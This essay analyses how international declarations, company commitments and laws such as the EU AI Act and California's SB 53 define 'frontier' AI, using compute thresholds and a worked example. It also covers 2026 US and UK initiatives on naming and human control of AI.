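Two weeks later, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Several commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 listed in the text among the models at that frontier, so they did not cover any product then on sale. A few days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceeded the best existing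 ones.

The first definition depends on what a model can do to people, while the other two depend on how it ranks against competing models. The British government mostly took the second approach. It convened the summit at Bletchley Park "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

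The United States used a rival term, "dual-use foundation models", in an executive order that President Biden signed two days before the summit. The order required developers of these models to report to the federal government, as Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order* describes. It defined them as models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The reporting requirement had an interim threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

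### "Match or exceed"

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today’s most advanced models". It also includes "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", so a program that can only design toxic molecules might qualify.

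The sentence is awkward, and its last clause, on matching the most advanced models, could also apply to narrow AI. A program that designs molecules cannot match a general-purpose model across its full range of tasks, so either the clause does not apply to such a program or the comparison is with other programs for the same task. The countries at Bletchley did not need to decide, because nothing in the Declaration depended on whether a particular program qualified.

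"Today's" can also be read in two ways. If it means November 2023, the category can only grow, because every model as good as GPT-4 belongs to it permanently, including later ones that can run on an office computer. If it means whenever someone applies the definition, each model soon drops out as better ones appear. Most people have used the term in the second way.

A moving definition is very useful to diplomats because it never needs updating. It always covers at least one model, the best one available. It also names no company or country, which probably made it easier for China, the United States and Saudi Arabia to sign the same text.

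The definition would be hard to apply because it depends on a comparison with other models. A company that starts training a model in March cannot know whether it will be a frontier model in July, because that depends on what competitors release in June. Outsiders cannot make the comparison if some of the best models are unreleased. It is also unclear how close a match has to be, or on which tests, since one model may lead in mathematics and trail in reading charts.

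The more serious problem is that a model's rank is a poor measure of its danger. A model that can help somebody break into a hospital's network can still do so after a better one comes out. It may then be more dangerous in practice, because older models tend to become cheaper and easier to obtain.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union joined the Declaration in 2023, and New Zealand joined a year later. They agreed that those developing frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. But the developers were not parties to the text, and the governments only "encourage" them to be open about their plans. The governments themselves undertook to study the risks together and to build "respective risk-based policies". These policies could differ according to national circumstances, so a government could cite its circumstances to justify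 doing almost nothing.

### Hiroshima, the Safety Report and Seoul

Three other texts used neighbouring terms. None of them was legally binding.

| Text | Term | Who took on commitments | What they were to do | How compliance was reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Frontier AI | Governments | Study risks together; build national policies | No procedure |
| G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct, October 2023 | Advanced AI systems | Organisations that chose to follow it | Eleven actions, such as testing before release and publishing a model's limitations | From 2025, answers to a questionnaire, which the OECD publishes |
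| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | General-purpose AI | Nobody | Nothing, since it reviews evidence | Not applicable |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Frontier AI | Sixteen companies at first, later twenty | Publish a safety framework and keep to it | Each company published its own |

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, began the Hiroshima Process under Japan's presidency. The process's code of conduct covers "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models and generative systems. This definition is relative, like Bletchley's, but it lacks Bletchley's rough test of whether a model matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models of the time.

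In practice, organisations decided for themselves whether they counted as advanced. Twenty answered the OECD's questionnaire in the first round in 2025, including OpenAI and Google but also telecommunications companies such as Japan's KDDI and Canada's TELUS, which were not competing to build the world's strongest models. Companies had a reason to place themselves in the category, because reporting under the Hiroshima code imposed no enforceable duty and let them tell customers that they followed a G7 standard. Governments in Geneva had the opposite incentive and tried to keep their weapons outside the description.

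Governments at Bletchley asked for a scientific review of the risks, which became the Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The interim version of May 2024 had "advanced AI" in its title but covered general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform, or that people can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. The report needed a more stable term, and a model remains general-purpose when a competitor releases a better one, so scientists could go on using evidence about a model that was two years old. The term is broad enough to include a modest model that a student can run at home, but this did no harm because the report imposed no duties.

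In Seoul, the companies kept the Bletchley term "frontier AI" but changed its meaning slightly. Their definition covers "models or systems", leaves out narrow AI, and compares AI with "the most advanced models" instead of "today's most advanced models". Dropping "today's" favours the reading in which the threshold rises as models improve. Because narrow AI is left out, the companies' promises don't cover a specialised biology program, however dangerous.

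The companies' promises were more specific than any commitment the governments had accepted. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. The evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with such policies in the spring of 2025.

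No official body was responsible for judging whether the frameworks were adequate or whether the companies followed them. The definition also gave some signatories a way to avoid reporting, because a company whose models had fallen behind could say it no longer had any frontier AI. The leading companies were plainly covered, so the definition made little difference to them, and where they set their own thresholds mattered more.

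### Paris and New Delhi

About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. The statement called for inclusive, open and sustainable AI and discussed jobs, energy use and access for poorer countries. It dropped the term "frontier AI". The signatories commended the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not develop them further.

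The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. Britain was therefore close to complaining that the subject of Bletchley had been dropped, although restoring the word alone would hardly have satisfied it. Three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

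The word "frontier" returned at New Delhi in February 2026, but in a text for companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Developers agreed to share anonymised findings on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. The participants included Indian start-ups such as Sarvam, whose models were much smaller than the best American ones, so the word seems to have meant little more than "a company that trains large models". The commitments also had a different purpose from Seoul's, since a company could meet both New Delhi commitments without deciding which risks were intolerable or when it would stop.

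The governments' own declaration in New Delhi focused on access, skills and economic benefits. About ninety countries and organisations endorsed it, including the United States and Britain, which had not signed in Paris. The less contentious subject brought them back, which is some evidence that they had objected to the content of the Paris text rather than to signing summit texts in general.

### A few developers or everybody affected

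The case for "frontier" is that it places duties on the developers best able to meet them. The few companies that can afford to train a model matching the world's best can also afford a team to test it. The rules would not apply to a shop that uses a chatbot or a university that trains a small model for research. The newest models' abilities are also the least understood, and the Declaration gives as a reason for concern that they "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". If a developer corrects a fault before release, its customers don't have to find it themselves.

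Critics said the word "frontier" directed attention to speculative disasters and away from people whom AI was already harming. More than a hundred civil society organisations and individuals made this complaint in an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, just before the Bletchley summit. They added that the companies building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for those systems, while workers and affected communities were mostly absent. On the summit's first day, the US vice president, Kamala Harris, asked in a speech in London whether the threat was not existential for an elderly man who lost his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. Helfrich (2024), in *The Harms of Terminology*, objected to the frontier metaphor itself, which she linked to colonial ideas of an empty land waiting for settlers.

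The Dutch childcare benefits scandal illustrates the critics' concern. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a program that scored applications for risk, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The program was far from the most advanced AI of its day. Neither the Seoul definition nor the Hiroshima one would cover it, and Bletchley's clause on narrow AI would cover it only if read broadly.

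The Declaration's wording partly supports the critics. It names housing, employment and justice among the areas where AI poses risks, and recognises that fairness, bias and privacy need attention. But both items on the countries' agenda concern frontier AI. The category can still be useful, because a government can have one rule for frontier models and another for benefits programs, as the EU does in its AI Act. It causes harm when a summit has time for only one subject, because the choice of term then excludes other risks before the talks begin.

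### Counting operations

Legislators could not fine a company for failing to test a "frontier" model unless the company could tell that it had one. So they adopted training computation as a criterion, measured in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The legal test is whether the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act thus puts Bletchley's formula into binding law and adds a numerical threshold to make it usable. A provider may argue that a model above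 the threshold lacks such capabilities, and the Commission may designate a model below it as carrying systemic risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains one must publish basic information when releasing it and report critical safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

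The revenue test protects small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing yet to sell could train one of the strongest models in the world without counting as "large". It would still have to report incidents, but not publish a plan for preventing them.

Training computation has merits as a test. A company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, the expense is hard to overlook, and the test doesn't require agreement on what intelligence is. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend it in *Training Compute Thresholds* as a first filter for picking out models for closer examination. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds*, argues that the relation between computation and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work.

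Two developments support Hooker's point about change. When EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, very few models had passed it. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty. Developers have also learned to get better answers by running a finished model longer on each question, and that computation does not count as training.

### One model in 2023 and again in 2026

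Take an invented language model, A, whose developer trains it with 4 × 10^25 operations and releases it in 2023, when it is among the best in the world. The developer has 10,000 chips, each of which sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so together they perform 4 × 10^18. Training takes

$$\frac{4\times10^{25}}{4\times10^{18}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 116 days. The same chips would pass the EU's line after 29 days and California's after 289.

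In 2026 another company releases model B, which does exactly as well as A on every test but needed only 4 × 10^24 operations, or less than twelve days on the same chips. A tenfold reduction in three years is plausible. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it falls to a tenth in a little over two years.

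The table applies each definition's wording as if both laws had existed in 2023. By 2026 the best models are far more capable than A and B.

| Definition | A in 2023 | A in 2026 | B in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, if "today" moves | Frontier | No | No |
| Bletchley, if "today" is November 2023 | Frontier | Frontier | Frontier |
| Seoul commitments | Frontier | No | No |
| Hiroshima code | Advanced | Probably not | Probably not |
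| International AI Safety Report | General-purpose | General-purpose | General-purpose |
| EU, above 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk, though the provider could contest it | No presumption, but the Commission could designate it |
| California, above 10^26 | No | No | No |

California's definition does not cover A, even in 2023, when A was one of the strongest models in the world, and whatever its developer's revenue. The law would cover A only if the developer used more than another 6 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it, which is more than the original training took.

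In 2026 the EU's number covers A but not B, although the two models can do the same things. If A can explain how to disable a water plant, so can B, and a criminal group could more easily afford to train B. The moving definitions cover neither model. Only the broadest term and the frozen reading of the Bletchley Declaration still cover B, and they would also cover many harmless models.

Testing what a model can do would avoid this, since A and B would get the same result. The US government began to move that way in June 2026, when an executive order set up a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order also provided for developers to voluntarily give the government access to models before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive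 Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). But developers can't run a capability test until they have a model, and a secret standard is difficult to plan around.

The choice will matter more if Congress gives a regulator the power to stop a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in December 2026, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. A company whose model was blocked would have a strong reason to go to court over whether the definition covered it.

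### "Super Intelligence" under the old definition

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". He had tried out the name at the UN General Assembly a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super" and "superior" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), and "super" won with 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

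Researchers and companies already use "superintelligence", generally for a so far hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. The order gives the two-word version, "super intelligence" (SI), a much wider meaning. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that SI is whatever the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act already defines as AI. The order left the scope of federal law unchanged.

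The order applies the name "Super Intelligence" to a statutory definition that is nearly the OECD's of 2019, including the condition that people define a system's objectives. The statute's definition adds that such systems turn their inputs into models and use them to suggest options. A spreadsheet that forecasts sales by regression arguably does this, in which case it would count as Super Intelligence. A large language model is less certain to qualify, because people define only some of its objectives and the statute keeps the words "human-defined", which the OECD dropped in 2023.

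The double meaning could cause trouble in legislation. A week before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). They meant one type of very advanced AI. An official who read the word in the order's sense would think the ban covered even spreadsheets. Any competent bill would define the term, but speeches and summit declarations seldom do.

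The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sixty days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition to Congress, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The draft would have no legal effect until Congress passed it. On 6 December, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still gave the statute's wording as the meaning of the term. She found both names on federal departments' websites. California's governor had ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near the level that "superintelligence" used to imply.

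The immediate problem for other governments is matching American terms to their own. Wiley warns of difficulties if federal terms diverge from those in international standards and state laws. If an American delegation asks to put "Super Intelligence" in a joint declaration, others may hesitate to sign what looks like a statement that machines have surpassed human intelligence. The delegation could truthfully reply that the term means the same as AI, but that would also be a good reason to keep "AI" in the text.

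On the day of the order, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its title uses the new name, but its commitments apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control: monitoring a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The White House later gave the companies until 31 December to hire the auditors.

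Mascellino's account of the two-page text mentions no test for which models count as frontier models. The accord doesn't need one while it is voluntary, because it covers only the companies that signed it, however capable other companies' models are. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have signed. But an auditor will need to know which of a company's models to examine. If the company decides, it could submit its flagship and leave out a smaller model that is just as good at finding ways into a bank's computers. The signatories foresee that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and legislators would then have to choose whether to define frontier models by a rank, a number or a test.

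### Control in the Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed to build an agreement on a different word. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on that basis. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four aims:

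- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it

The first aim comes closest to defining control. It combines three requirements, and a system can meet some of them without meeting the others. A trading program might do exactly what its owner wants but too fast for anyone to step in. A chatbot might be easy to switch off even though nobody can tell when it is wrong. The aim also doesn't specify who "people" are. A company may have perfect control over a model that the government of the country where the company operates cannot stop.

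Burnham's principle covers all "AI systems", but the danger he described comes from frontier models, especially AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. If a laboratory's AI designs the next model, runs the experiments and writes the code, a director who approves the plan in January and reads the results in June has arguably retained control. So has a director who must approve every experiment, but that director's laboratory would work far more slowly. The question of what counts as human control also divided the weapons talks, where three months earlier a British delegate had argued that human control was just one of the controls the law might require.

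G20 members could probably all endorse the principle as it stands, since no government says it wants to lose control of AI. The standards meant to define it in practice would be harder to negotiate. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of these standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. To test a laboratory against them, an inspector would need to know which models they cover, which decisions a person has to make, and how quickly that person must be able to stop the work.
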